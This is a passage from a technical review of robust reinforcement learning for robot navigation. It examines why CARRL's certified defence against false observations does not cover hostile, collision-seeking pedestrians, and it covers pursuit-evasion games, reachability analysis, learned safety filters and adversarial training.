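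Results for teams of agents are more mixed. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained agents whose actions change little when their observations change slightly. This training also helped when the speed of the cars changed in a simulated traffic network. To handle malicious teammates, they added a separate training term that limits how much the estimated value can change when a few agents act differently. They also found that an earlier method designed for hostile actions gave some protection against noisy observations. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on cooperative teams and found that robustness to one kind of disturbance doesn't reliably carry over to another.

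## Why does the guarantee not carry over from observations to behaviour?

The drop in collisions with hostile pedestrians was observed in experiments and does not follow from CARRL's guarantee. The guarantee limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one, provided that the pedestrian's real position lies within ε_rob of the reported one. If the robot sees a pursuer perfectly, the error is zero and this condition holds. But the guarantee also depends on accurate Q-values, and the robot learned those among pedestrians who never pursued it.

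### A correct limit on the wrong values

Everett and colleagues bound Q-values for next states drawn from the training model, P, but with a hostile pedestrian, the next states come from P_λ.

The equations for the two threats differ in one place. For a robot with policy π under a fixed observation adversary ν, Zhang and colleagues show that the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ π(a | ν(s)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R + γ · V(s′)]

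where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. For a hostile pedestrian whom the robot sees accurately, the equation becomes

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Σ P_λ(s′ | s, a) · [R + γ · V(s′)]

In the first equation the adversary affects only which action the robot takes. Zhang and colleagues point out that ν and π can merge into a single policy, so a robot with a fixed sensor fault is equivalent to one that drives worse in an unchanged world. A better rule for choosing actions can undo some of that damage. In the second equation the robot observes the true state, but its actions have different consequences from those it learned. More recent work on observation robustness, such as Nakanishi and colleagues', still alters only the robot's input, not the transition model.

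Zhang and colleagues prove that false observations can reduce a robot's value by at most a constant times the largest change they can cause in its action probabilities. In the extreme case, a robot ignores the pedestrian and always drives straight to its goal. False reports about the pedestrian never change its actions, so they don't reduce its value. This robot is perfectly robust to false observations of the pedestrian, but a pursuer would find it very easy to hit because it never moves out of the way.

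The certificate can fail in less extreme cases too. In the earlier plaza example, with ε_rob at 0.20 metres, the robot took the detour with a certificate of 0.32. Suppose the pedestrian charges for several seconds before losing interest. The detour ends in a collision after 4 seconds, which is worth about −0.20 at a discount of 0.95 per second. Driving away and then returning would get the robot to the doorway after 20 seconds, which is worth 0.36. The detour is therefore 0.56 worse than the best action. The limit of 0.32 still holds for the network's Q-values, but those values no longer describe the rewards the robot will get.

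Everett and colleagues list certified defences against uncertain transition models among the open questions at the end of their paper.

### How far can the values move?

If the Q-values are known to be within α of the true values, adding 2α to the certificate makes it valid again. One can work out a limit on α for a pedestrian who follows the hostile model only part of the time.

Take a robot with a fixed policy and a reward that depends only on the state. At each step, the next state follows a hostile model H with probability |λ| and the original model P otherwise. Let V be the original values and V_λ the values with the hostile pedestrian. Subtracting one value equation from the other gives

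V − V_λ = γ · |λ| · (PV − HV) + γ · P_λ(V − V_λ)

where PV is the average of V over the next states under P, and likewise for the others. PV and HV are both averages of the same set of values, so they can't differ by more than the spread of those values, D. The last term is at most γ times the largest gap between V and V_λ anywhere. If Δ is that largest gap, then Δ ≤ γ|λ|D + γΔ, and therefore

Δ ≤ γ|λ|D / (1 − γ)

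This is a special case of a standard result called the *simulation lemma*. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a general version in the same way, by bounding the error at a single step and adding up the errors over time.

Suppose γ is 0.9 per one-second block and the pedestrian pursues the robot in 20% of blocks. D is at most 1.25, the distance from −0.25 for a collision to 1 for an arrival. The bound is then 2.25, which is uninformative because no two values on the plaza can differ by more than 1.25.

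Part of the problem lies in the derivation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it counts the same disruption more than once. At |λ| = 0.2 it adds another 20% at every step and reaches 100% after five, although the chance of at least one pursuit in five blocks is only 67%. They derive the tightest possible bound for their setting. The same reasoning works on the plaza, where every value lies between −0.25 and 1, and gives

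Δ ≤ γ|λ|D / (1 − γ(1 − |λ|))

With the same numbers, the limit is 0.80, or 64% of the full range. That is informative, but it doesn't make the certificate informative. The limit holds for every fixed policy, so it also holds for the best achievable values and can serve as α. The 2α term then adds 1.6 to the certificate, which is again more than the full range. With γ at 0.95, as in the earlier plaza example, the simple bound rises to 4.75 and the tighter one to 0.99.

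The bound is useful only if the pedestrian very rarely pursues the robot. Suppose the best action's value is 0.10 higher than the next best's, as it was for going straight over the detour. Their order is guaranteed to stay the same only if both values change by less than 0.05. At γ = 0.9, the tighter bound ensures this when the pedestrian pursues the robot for less than about one second in every three and a half minutes.

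These are worst-case figures, and the actual change in value may be much smaller. The calculation assumes that each pursuit could take the robot from the best possible situation to the worst, but a pursuit that starts on the far side of the plaza may change very little. *MoMA* (2024) has a version of the lemma that averages the difference between the two models over the states the robot visits. If a pedestrian turned hostile only at close range, a robot that kept its distance would seldom visit the states where the models differ, and the bound would shrink. The λ pedestrian draws at the same rate everywhere, so averaging doesn't shrink the bound in that case.

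### A fixed square and a moving pedestrian

Even if the Q-values were right for most of what followed, the region of positions that the robot considers is too small to cover a pursuit. In the tests with false positions, reward peaked at an ε_rob of about 0.1 metres. A pedestrian walking at an assumed 1 metre per second covers that distance in 0.1 seconds. After one second, the pedestrian could be anywhere within a metre of the starting point, a circle of about 3.1 square metres, while the robot considers a square of 0.04 square metres.

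The comparison is worse if the robot expects the pedestrian to keep walking in a straight line. This table gives the distance between the pedestrian's expected and actual positions after a sudden turn, ignoring the time needed to change direction:

| Time since the turn | Turns 30° | Turns 90° | Turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.05 m | 0.14 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.26 m | 0.71 m | 1.00 m |
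| 1 s | 0.52 m | 1.41 m | 2.00 m |
| 2 s | 1.04 m | 2.83 m | 4.00 m |

Even a turn of 6 degrees puts the pedestrian more than 0.1 metres off the expected line within a second.

Frequent measurements don't make up for a square that is too small to cover a whole second of the pedestrian's movement. If the robot decides ten times a second, the pedestrian moves only 0.1 metres between decisions, and a fresh square each time keeps the robot's information about the pedestrian's current position up to date. But every decision still rests on the forecast that the pedestrian will behave like those in training. If that forecast is wrong, the robot may repeat the mistake ten times a second and drive into a position it can't escape, even though each square contained the pedestrian.

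A larger ε_rob doesn't solve the problem either. An ε_rob of 1 metre would cover a second of pursuit, but reward already fell sharply above about 0.2 metres in the tests with false positions.

A better solution is to let the region grow with time, which the method of Kuang and colleagues does in effect. They train with

Q(s, a) = R + γ · average over s′ of [min V(s″), over all s″ in B(s′)]

where B(s′) contains the states within ε of the next state s′. V is itself built from such Q-values, so the minimum is taken again at every later step and the displacements add up. With ten steps a second and an ε of 0.1 metres, the worst case allows for a displacement of 0.1 metres after one step and a full metre after ten. That is enough to cover a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second. CARRL takes the minimum only once, over values that assume no later displacement.

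Kuang and colleagues' calculation is equivalent to preparing for the worst transition model in a set only when the motion is deterministic and the Wasserstein distance defines the set. Their practical version replaces the exact minimum with an estimate, which subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute sensitivities. This estimate resembles CARRL's formula for a square but doesn't have the guarantee.

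Two variants of the method were used to test how much each part contributes. The first, which is closer to CARRL, used the worst nearby state only when improving the policy. The second used it only when learning the values. Both parts mattered for robustness to changes in mass and friction.

### Errors that persist

Movements accumulate over time, but observation errors do not. An attacker who shifts each reported position by up to 0.1 metres never makes it wrong by more than 0.1 metres, however long the attack lasts. The total effect of real displacements depends on their directions. Ten sideways pushes of 0.1 metres, each to the left or right at random, typically leave a pedestrian about 0.32 metres off course, while ten pushes in the same direction leave them a metre off course.

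Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, studied disturbances that persist. Most earlier work limits only the size of a disturbance at each step, so a simulated wind could blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. Liang and colleagues add a limit on how much the disturbance can change between steps, which makes it a *temporally coupled* perturbation. In most of their tests, this second limit was a fifth of the first, so a disturbance needed ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other.

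Every temporally coupled attack also satisfies the usual rule, so a perfect attacker could do at least as much damage without the second limit. In practice, the restricted attackers did more damage to an established robust method, and relaxing the second limit reduced the damage. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes, and because an attacker with fewer options finds a good attack more easily. The earlier defences had looked stronger than they were because the attackers used to test them had missed the steady pushes.

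Their own defence, GRAD, treats the problem as a game in which the robot and the attacker each keep a collection of policies and train new ones against a mixture of the other's. On five simulated walking and running robots, GRAD's average reward under coupled attacks on observations was 45% higher than the strongest earlier method's. When the attacker instead disturbed the actions of a simulated humanoid, GRAD's average reward was 17% higher under ordinary attacks and 40% higher under coupled ones.

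None of these attackers was a pedestrian, but a pedestrian pursuing the robot is a persistent disturbance. Even the λ script holds each choice for a full second. In the CARRL experiments, each false position was chosen independently of the previous one, so they provide little evidence of how the defence handles a persistent disturbance.

### Direction and intent

The square covers only the pedestrian's position, and the robot treats the reported velocity as exact. If a pedestrian is walking west, the robot allows for them being 10 centimetres closer and still walking west, but not for them being about to turn south.

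CARRL's formula would allow a designer to add uncertainty about velocity. For a pedestrian walking west at 1 metre per second, the designer would need an uncertainty of 2 metres per second along the east-west axis and 1 metre per second along the north-south axis to cover every direction at that speed. Such a wide range would make CARRL's bounds very loose. The robot would still misjudge a pursuer, because none of the southbound pedestrians in training turned again to follow it.

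Intent is harder to include because the robot's input contains nothing about it. Two pedestrians of the same size, at the same position and velocity, produce the same observation even if one is crossing the plaza and the other is about to charge. The robot therefore computes the same Q-values and takes the same action for both. This is true for every value of ε_rob, because the regions around identical observations are also identical. The robot could tell the two pedestrians apart only with more information, such as how each had moved over the past few seconds.

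### Driven into unfamiliar territory

A pursuer also changes which situations the robot gets into. In training, pedestrians would rarely have followed close behind the robot and matched each of its turns. A robot that swerves away from a pursuer may soon be followed in this way, and its network would then be extrapolating Q-values from quite different encounters.

Even without a pursuer, a high ε_rob can take the robot into unfamiliar states by making it more cautious. A pursuing pedestrian can add to this effect by following the robot as it swerves more widely.

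The certificate does not reflect this, because it measures how much the network's output varies within the square, not how much training data supports that output. If the network gives nearly the same values across an unfamiliar region, the certificate there will be small even if all the values are wrong. How to account for unexplored states in a guaranteed way is another open question in the CARRL paper.

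### What does carry over

Part of the guarantee also applies to real movement. Suppose the robot measures the pedestrian's position correctly, and somebody then bumps the pedestrian 10 centimetres to one side. The pedestrian keeps the same velocity and afterwards behaves like those in training. For the robot, this is the same as a measurement that was wrong by 10 centimetres. If ε_rob is at least 0.1 metres and the learned Q-values are right, the chosen action is still worth at least its certified lower bound.

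A short sensor delay can have the same effect. If the robot's information is 0.1 seconds old, a pedestrian walking at a steady 1 metre per second has moved 0.1 metres since the measurement.

So the guarantee protects the robot against a single displacement no larger than the region, as long as the behaviour it trained for then resumes. At 1 metre per second, an ε_rob of 0.1 metres covers a charge that lasts 0.1 seconds. The shortest charge in the λ script lasts ten times as long. The defence may still prevent a collision during such a charge, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

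### Evidence from cooperative teams

The argument so far concerns one defence and one guarantee. Li and colleagues (2025) tested more broadly whether systems that withstand one kind of disturbance also withstand others. Their 18 tasks involved robot hands, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic control and voltage control in power grids.

For every task, they trained teams of agents without any disturbance, using 34 variants of the training settings and five random seeds. Testing each of the resulting 3,060 combinations under 27 conditions gives the total of 82,620 experiments. Of the 13 kinds of disturbance, six falsified observations, six altered actions, and one changed features of the environment such as mass. The false observations and altered actions could be random, chosen greedily to do harm, or learned by an attacker, and they affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly.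 The altered actions came from a mixture like the one behind λ, with a weight of 10% or 20% on the disturbed policy.

Li and colleagues tested each kind of disturbance in two ways. For *robustness*, the disturbance continued throughout the run, like a pursuit. For *resilience*, the team being tested started from a disturbed state and then ran undisturbed, as if after a single bump. In their case studies, some teams recovered well from a disturbed start but failed when the disturbance continued, while others did the reverse.

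They then calculated how strongly robustness to each kind of disturbance correlated with robustness to the others. Correlations were significantly lower between the three categories (observations, actions and environment) than within them, with F(2, 153) = 9.53 for robustness and 14.51 for resilience (both p < 0.001). Correlations were also lower between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents, with F(1, 142) = 4.36 and 7.00 (p < 0.05).

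Li and colleagues describe the three categories as uncorrelated, which is a stronger claim than these tests support, because a significantly lower correlation can still be well above zero. The main test also appears to have used 156 correlations, although 13 kinds of disturbance form only 78 distinct pairs. If each pair was counted twice, the corrected statistics would be about 4.7 and 7.1, which would still be significant at the 5% level but would be weaker evidence.

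Under mild disturbances, the teams that performed best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A well-trained robot might therefore cope with both slightly wrong positions and slightly odd pedestrians, but not with both larger errors and determined pursuers.

This study is indirect evidence about CARRL. Its agents were cooperating, and no outsider chased them. It also compared teams that happened to differ in robustness, not teams with and without a defence against false observations. It supports testing each kind of disturbance separately, but it can't show how well a particular defence protects against a pursuer.

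Li and colleagues give EIR-MAPPO, a method for coping with hostile actions, as an example of robustness that failed to transfer, because it remained vulnerable to false observations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. They trained teams in which any member might turn hostile and the others had to infer from its behaviour whether it had. They treated the hostile member as a change in the transition model. However, their teams also outperformed earlier methods when the attacker falsified observations. The two accounts can both be true, since a method may outperform earlier ones and still lose a lot of reward. Some robustness may therefore carry over from behaviour to observations, but CARRL would need it to carry over from observations to behaviour.

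### Attacks through what the robot sees

A defence like CARRL might help against hostile behaviour that causes failures through the robot's input. For example, the runner fell over when its opponent lay on the ground. Everett and colleagues remark that such an opponent essentially becomes an observation adversary, even though the observations are accurate.

Whether CARRL would help depends on how the network's error varies with the pedestrian's position. Suppose the network wrongly values a sharp right turn at 0.9 when the pedestrian stands in a patch 5 centimetres wide, and correctly values it at 0.1 when they stand anywhere else. Going straight is worth 0.6 wherever the pedestrian stands. An ordinary robot turns right whenever the pedestrian stands in the patch. A CARRL robot with an ε_rob of 0.1 metres also considers positions outside the patch, where the turn is worth only 0.1, so it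 goes straight.

The same rule can make the opposite error worse. Suppose the network wrongly values going straight at 0.1 inside the patch and correctly at 0.6 outside it, while the right turn is worth 0.3 everywhere. The ordinary robot turns unnecessarily only when the pedestrian stands in the patch, but the defended robot does so whenever its square overlaps the patch. The pedestrian can therefore cause the mistake from a larger area.

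If the error extends over a region much larger than the square, the defence has little effect, because there are errors at the neighbouring positions too. This may have happened in Lim and Soh's box task, where the robot had seen the human in only a small part of the area the human could reach. Neither their robots nor the runner had a defence like CARRL, so those experiments don't show how often one would have helped.

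## When can a collision-seeking pedestrian be avoided at all?

A robot that can't brake and turns slowly will hit a pedestrian who steps out half a metre ahead of it, however good its policy is. If the pedestrian starts far enough away, the same robot can avoid even one who does everything possible to hit it.

Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter (2014), in *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game*, worked out when one vehicle on an open plane can avoid one collision-seeking pedestrian. The vehicle drives at a constant speed v_e and has a minimum turning radius R. The pedestrian walks at a constant speed v_p and can change direction instantly. The pedestrian wins by getting within a distance c of the vehicle, and the vehicle wins if that never happens. The game reverses the roles in Rufus Isaacs's older "homicidal chauffeur" problem, in which a fast but clumsy car tries to run down a slow,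 agile pedestrian.

Because the pedestrian can turn instantly, their current direction of travel doesn't matter, so their distance ahead of the vehicle and their distance to one side fully describe the situation. The vehicle's response also doesn't depend on predicting intentions, because every pedestrian in the game is treated as about to charge. CARRL, by contrast, can't distinguish a pedestrian who is about to charge from one who is crossing the plaza.

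### Speed and starting position

A pedestrian who is faster than the vehicle always catches it eventually. The vehicle can only delay the collision by turning away and driving straight, after which the gap shrinks at v_p − v_e, the pedestrian's speed minus the vehicle's. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second, the pedestrian starts 10 metres directly behind it, and they touch when 0.3 metres apart. A pedestrian moving at 1.5 metres per second catches the robot after 19 seconds. One moving at 1.05 metres per second takes more than three minutes, by which time the robot may have reached its destination. Many people walk faster than 1 metre per second, so a slow robot can't count on outrunning someone determined to hit it.

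If the pedestrian is no faster than the vehicle, whether the vehicle can avoid them depends on the starting position. Exarchos and Tsiotras, in *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game*, give a short proof for the simplest case, where both parties are points and c is zero. Suppose the pedestrian starts level with the vehicle or behind it, and the vehicle drives straight on. After t seconds, the vehicle is more than v_e·t from the pedestrian's starting point. The pedestrian is at most v_p·t from that point, so they can't have reached the vehicle.

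For bodies of real size, being level isn't quite enough. Let s be the angle between the vehicle's heading and the direction of the pedestrian. A pedestrian who walks straight at the vehicle approaches at v_p, while the vehicle moves away from them at −v_e · cos s. The gap stops shrinking once

cos s ≤ −v_p / v_e

A pedestrian who is almost touching the vehicle and moves at half its speed can't get any closer if they are 120 degrees or more from its direction of travel. If they move as fast as the vehicle, this is true only when they are directly behind it.

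The vehicle's best response to a dangerous pedestrian ahead is to turn away as sharply as it can until the pedestrian is far enough round behind it. Exarchos and colleagues prove this for every combination of speeds, turning radius and contact distance.

### How far ahead the danger reaches

The *barrier* is the curve that separates positions from which the pedestrian can force a collision from positions the vehicle can escape. Together with the disk of radius c around the vehicle, it encloses the *collision zone*. Wang, Nielsen and Smith (2022), in *A Pursuit Evasion Approach for Avoiding an Inattentive Human*, write the curve as

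x(τ) = R · cos(v_e τ / R) − R + (c + v_p τ) · sin(s̄ − v_e τ / R)

y(τ) = R · sin(v_e τ / R) + (c + v_p τ) · cos(s̄ − v_e τ / R)

The vehicle starts at the origin and faces along the y-axis. The angle at which the gap stops shrinking is s̄ = arccos(−v_p / v_e). These equations describe a pedestrian on the vehicle's right, and mirroring them gives the case for the left.

Each point on the curve represents a near miss. The vehicle turns hard left for τ seconds, and the terms in R alone give its position at the end of the turn. The pedestrian starts c + v_p·τ from that position and walks straight towards it. After τ seconds, the pedestrian is exactly c from the vehicle, and at that moment the gap stops shrinking. The curve and its mirror image meet straight ahead of the vehicle, at the tip of the zone.

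This example uses R = 1 metre, v_e = 1 metre per second and c = 0.3 metres. A robot turning left circles a point 1 metre to its left. A static obstacle straight ahead is safe if it is at least 1.3 metres from that point, so by Pythagoras the tip is √(1.3² − 1²) = 0.83 metres ahead of the robot. For a pedestrian as fast as the robot, the equation for the tip reduces to 0.3 + τ = tan(τ/2). The solution is τ = 2.44 seconds, which puts the tip 2.74 metres ahead.

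| Pedestrian's speed | Zone reaches ahead | Hard turn needed at the tip | Time to contact if nobody turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static obstacle) | 0.83 m | 0.69 s (40°) | 0.5 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.57 m | 1.26 s (72°) | 0.8 s |
| 1 m/s | 2.74 m | 2.44 s (140°) | 1.2 s |

At equal speeds, the zone is widest 1 metre ahead of the robot, where it extends 0.87 metres to each side. With the 60-centimetre contact distance of the earlier plaza examples, the zone's tip would be 3.12 metres away. All these distances are far larger than the 0.1 metres of position error at which CARRL worked best.

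A more agile robot has a much smaller zone. Halving the turning radius to 0.5 metres, with the pedestrian still at 1 metre per second, brings the tip of the zone in from 2.74 to 1.56 metres. Halving the pedestrian's speed instead would bring it in by about the same amount.

The solution also describes the worst possible attacker, at least when the robot is as fast as the pedestrian or faster. This attacker walks in a straight line to where the robot will be after its turn. The pedestrian in the CARRL experiment aims at the robot's projected position and has to correct its aim each time the robot turns. A robot may therefore escape the CARRL pedestrian from inside the collision zone, where the worst possible attacker would have caught it.

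### When something blocks the way out

A robot needs space to turn hard. Suppose a lamppost stands 1 metre ahead of the robot and 1 metre to its left. A robot driving straight passes it with plenty of room. But if a pedestrian as fast as the robot reaches the barrier slightly to the right of straight ahead, the robot has to turn left for about 2.4 seconds, and it hits the lamppost after 1.3 seconds.

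Wang and colleagues extend the game to this situation. They define the *default escape route* as the area that must be free of obstacles for the hard turn to succeed, which is the ground the static obstacle's collision zone covers as the robot turns. A simple safe rule is for the robot to turn away as soon as the lamppost reaches the edge of this area, but it then makes a detour even if the pedestrian is far away and has no interest in the robot.

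Their *event-triggered* rule keeps the robot on its path for longer. If the pedestrian reaches the barrier, the robot turns hard away. If the lamppost reaches the edge of the escape route, the robot checks whether it could instead pass between the lamppost and the pedestrian, with a turn, a straight stretch and another turn if necessary. If no such manoeuvre exists, it turns away at once. Otherwise it drives on and keeps checking, starting the manoeuvre only at the last moment it would still work. For these checks, the robot assumes the pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle that grows at their walking speed.

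Wang and colleagues prove that a robot following this rule never collides if its path is straight, its turning radius is larger than c, and it is at least as fast as the pedestrian. The proof also assumes that there is one obstacle, on the opposite side of the robot from the pedestrian, that a safe strategy exists at the start, and that the pedestrian gives up once the robot has got away. A determined attacker wouldn't give up, and the robot has to turn back towards its goal at some point, which could start the encounter again.

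The simulations compared this rule with the simple one. The robot moved at 1 metre per second and the pedestrian at 0.6, with up to 1,000 random placements for each kind of walk.

| Obstacle | Pedestrian's walk | Extra time on the path | Reduction in task time | Reduction in path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the path | Diagonally across | 0.75 s | 10% | 51% |
| Beside the path | Straight across | 0.73 s | 7% | 43% |
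| Beside the path | Parallel to the path | 0.20 s | 20% | 83% |
| On the path | Diagonally across | 0.18 s | 10% | 66% |
| On the path | Parallel to the path | 0.21 s | −2% | −9% |

Less than a second of patience roughly halved the deviation from the path in most cases. The last row is an exception because the robot sometimes swerved towards the pedestrian to get round the obstacle and then had to swerve back. These simulated pedestrians followed set walks and didn't chase the robot, so the case for safety against a hostile pedestrian depends on the proof.

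Wang and colleagues also tried the velocity obstacle method, an established way to avoid moving objects. It kept the robot closer to its path but can't guarantee safety when a pedestrian squeezes the robot against an obstacle.

### Stopping, and other things the game leaves out

Neither the vehicle in the game nor the robot in the CARRL experiment could brake, but most real delivery robots can, and many safety rules depend on braking. *Passive safety*, for example, requires a robot to stop completely before any collision. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) achieves this by keeping the robot out of *inevitable collision states*, in which it would hit something within a certain time whatever it did.

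Passive safety is a sensible standard when people walk round a stationary robot, but a collision-seeking pedestrian will walk into it. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to stopping rules under ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, noting that even a distracted person may walk into a stopped robot. Stopping still has some value because it halves the impact speed when the robot and pedestrian approach head-on at 1 metre per second each. The game does not reflect this benefit, since every contact counts as the same defeat.

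Assuming that the pedestrian can turn instantly is cautious, because a real person needs a moment to change direction and the true collision zone is therefore somewhat smaller. Underestimating the pedestrian's speed is more dangerous. A robot designed for a pedestrian speed of 0.5 metres per second will wait to react until the pedestrian is 1.57 metres ahead, which is too late if they can walk at 1 metre per second.

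The game also has only one pursuer. Braun, Coutinho and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Explicit Solutions to the Prying-Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion Differential Game*, show how much harder two can be. They study a related game in which an agile pedestrian tries to stay within a certain range of a faster vehicle. For two pedestrians they have only partial solutions, which cover pedestrians who stand still and vehicles at least twice as fast as their pursuers. (Solutions don't always carry over between these games either. With one pedestrian, the vehicle's best escape is sometimes to drive straight through them.)

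### Computing the zone numerically

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis* can compute the collision zone numerically when no formula exists. The analysis assigns each state z a value V(z), which is the smallest clearance the robot will have from then on if it moves to maximize that clearance and the pedestrian moves to minimize it. If V(z) is negative, the pedestrian can force a collision from z.

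Braking in front of a wall is a simple example. A robot that is p metres from the wall, approaches it at speed v and can slow down at a rate of b has the value

V = p − v² / (2b)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 1 metre to stop. At 1.5 metres from the wall, V is 0.5. At 0.8 metres, V is −0.2, and the robot will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

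For a robot and a pedestrian, the computer covers the possible states with a grid and sets V at every grid point to the present clearance. It then works backwards in small time steps, and at each step it replaces V(z) with

min { clearance(z), max over u of min over d of V(z′) }

where u is the robot's action, d is the pedestrian's, and z′ is the state that follows from both. The values near a collision fall first, and the fall spreads outwards until nothing changes any more. This method can include braking, acceleration and limits on how fast a person turns.

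Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is limited by the size of its grid. With 80 points for each variable, every new variable multiplies the number of states by 80. The suicidal pedestrian game has two variables and therefore 6,400 states, but four variables give 41 million and six give 262 billion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, calls its direct application intractable in most cases for this reason. The practical limit is about five or six variables. A robot and a pedestrian who can both change speed need five: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each speed. A second pedestrian adds four more.

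### Learned safety filters

*CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) avoids the large grid by solving the problem for one pedestrian at a time. The robot drives at 0.25 to 1 metre per second and can't stop. The pedestrian walks at up to 1.2 metres per second and steers at the robot as dangerously as a limited turning rate allows. This problem has four variables, and solving it on a coarser grid of 1.28 million points takes about 10 seconds. A small neural network then learns the values in five and a half minutes.

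In a crowd, the network gives one value for each pedestrian, and a smooth version of the minimum combines them. A *safety filter* then uses the combined value to check the commands of an ordinary planner. It changes a command only if the combined value would otherwise fall too quickly, and it makes the smallest change that prevents this.

This filter was the most successful method in the simulated crowds described earlier, where pedestrians ignored the robot. With fifteen pedestrians, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of the best of four other planners. Its routes were about as long and as quick as theirs, so it didn't avoid collisions by taking long detours. In a single real-world trial, a small quadrotor using the filter got past five moving drones, while two other filters led to collisions.

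Against a collision-seeking pedestrian, the model's limit on turning matters more than these results. The pedestrian can be faster than the robot, and a faster pedestrian who can turn at will can always catch it. The computed danger zone still ends a few metres ahead of the robot, because the model limits the pedestrian's turning to 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) per second, so turning round takes 9 seconds. The limit suits people strolling towards a destination, but somebody who wants to hit the robot can turn in a fraction of that time. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, which reports the same experiments, lists turns sharper than the limit among the likely causes of the remaining collisions. Removing the limit wouldn't help, because no state would then count as safe.

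The network can also be wrong. Its design keeps the predicted value from exceeding the present clearance, so it never labels an actual collision as safe, but it may still give a positive value to a state from which a collision is inevitable. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that such errors can go unnoticed when a single network covers many arrangements of obstacles. They train theirs so that the region it labels safe starts cautiously small and grows outwards.

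Other methods do without the grid. Feng (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learned accurate values for problems with up to 80 variables and used the method to keep a physical model racing car from crashing. That would be enough for a robot and many pedestrians, though Feng didn't test the method with pedestrians.

### Which collisions count against the robot

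A collision that no policy could have avoided is not evidence against the policy being tested. Researchers who test self-driving cars have run into this problem because an attacker trained to cause crashes readily learns to cause unavoidable ones. *FREA* (2024) therefore guides its attacking vehicles using the *largest feasible region*, the set of states from which the best possible driver could still avoid a collision. This produced more near misses and far fewer unavoidable crashes.

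The region is hard to measure. *SaFeR* (2026), which uses it in a similar way, notes that a tester usually has to estimate it by watching a car that follows one fixed policy. The estimate covers only part of the true region, because a better driver could have avoided a collision from more states. A tester who relies on it will dismiss some crashes as unavoidable when the car was at fault.

For one pedestrian on an open plaza, the barrier shows exactly when the robot can avoid a collision. Suppose a pedestrian as fast as the robot steps out from behind a parked van 1 metre ahead of the robot. With the numbers used above, the pedestrian is inside the collision zone from the moment the robot can see them. If the same pedestrian approaches in the open from 10 metres away, the robot has several seconds in which it could still turn and avoid the collision. Both encounters may end in a collision,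 but only the second is a failure of the policy. The tester has to look at where the encounter began, because almost any collision is unavoidable in its last second.

In the CARRL experiment, the robot could change its heading by up to 30 degrees at each step. If it took five steps a second, its turning radius at 1 metre per second was about 0.4 metres. With that turning radius and a contact distance of 60 centimetres, a pedestrian no faster than the robot could force a collision only from within about 1.6 metres of the robot. The robot would have been able to avoid most collisions with such a pedestrian, even at λ = −1.

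The game has no doorway, though, so it can't show whether the robot could have escaped the pedestrian and still reached its goal. If the pedestrian is faster than the robot, every chase ends in a collision unless the robot reaches its goal or the run times out first. The measured collision rate then depends on the length of the run as well as on the policy.

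## Do defences that model behaviour work better?

Some defences that model behaviour did work better in the few tests that included a hostile opponent. Training against opponents that learn cut a simulated car's collisions by 90%, and it was the only kind of training that helped a simulated four-legged robot get past a hostile obstacle. Other defences react to unusual behaviour, or plan for the worst case only at critical moments. Researchers have tested these mainly on people who are fast, erratic or inattentive.

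### Letting both sides learn

Training an adversary against a frozen robot exposes the robot's weaknesses but doesn't repair them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game in which the robot learns too, and one side's gain is the other's loss. If J(π, μ) is the total discounted reward the robot can expect with policy π against an adversary with policy μ, the aim is

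max over π of min over μ of J(π, μ)

A robot that solves this problem is ready for the worst adversary the simulator allows. Its value function also includes the effects of hostile behaviour, which CARRL's Q-values leave out.

According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), the original adversary disturbed the physics, for example by pushing on the robot's joints or changing gravity or friction, rather than acting as another agent. Researchers still build on the same game, as in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026). But a robot prepared for slippery floors isn't necessarily prepared for a pursuer. Preparing it for one requires an adversary that controls something moving around the robot.

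The game also tends to produce adversaries that are too strong to learn from. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the adversary's best choice is almost always the largest possible disturbance. They add a cooperative term to the adversary's reward so the adversary starts with weak disturbances and strengthens them as the vehicle improves.

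### An opponent the car can always avoid

*ARC* (Adversarially Robust Control; Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) instead restricts what the adversary can do. The car under training follows another car on a motorway and controls only its accelerator and brake. The adversary drives the car in front and earns more reward the closer the follower gets.

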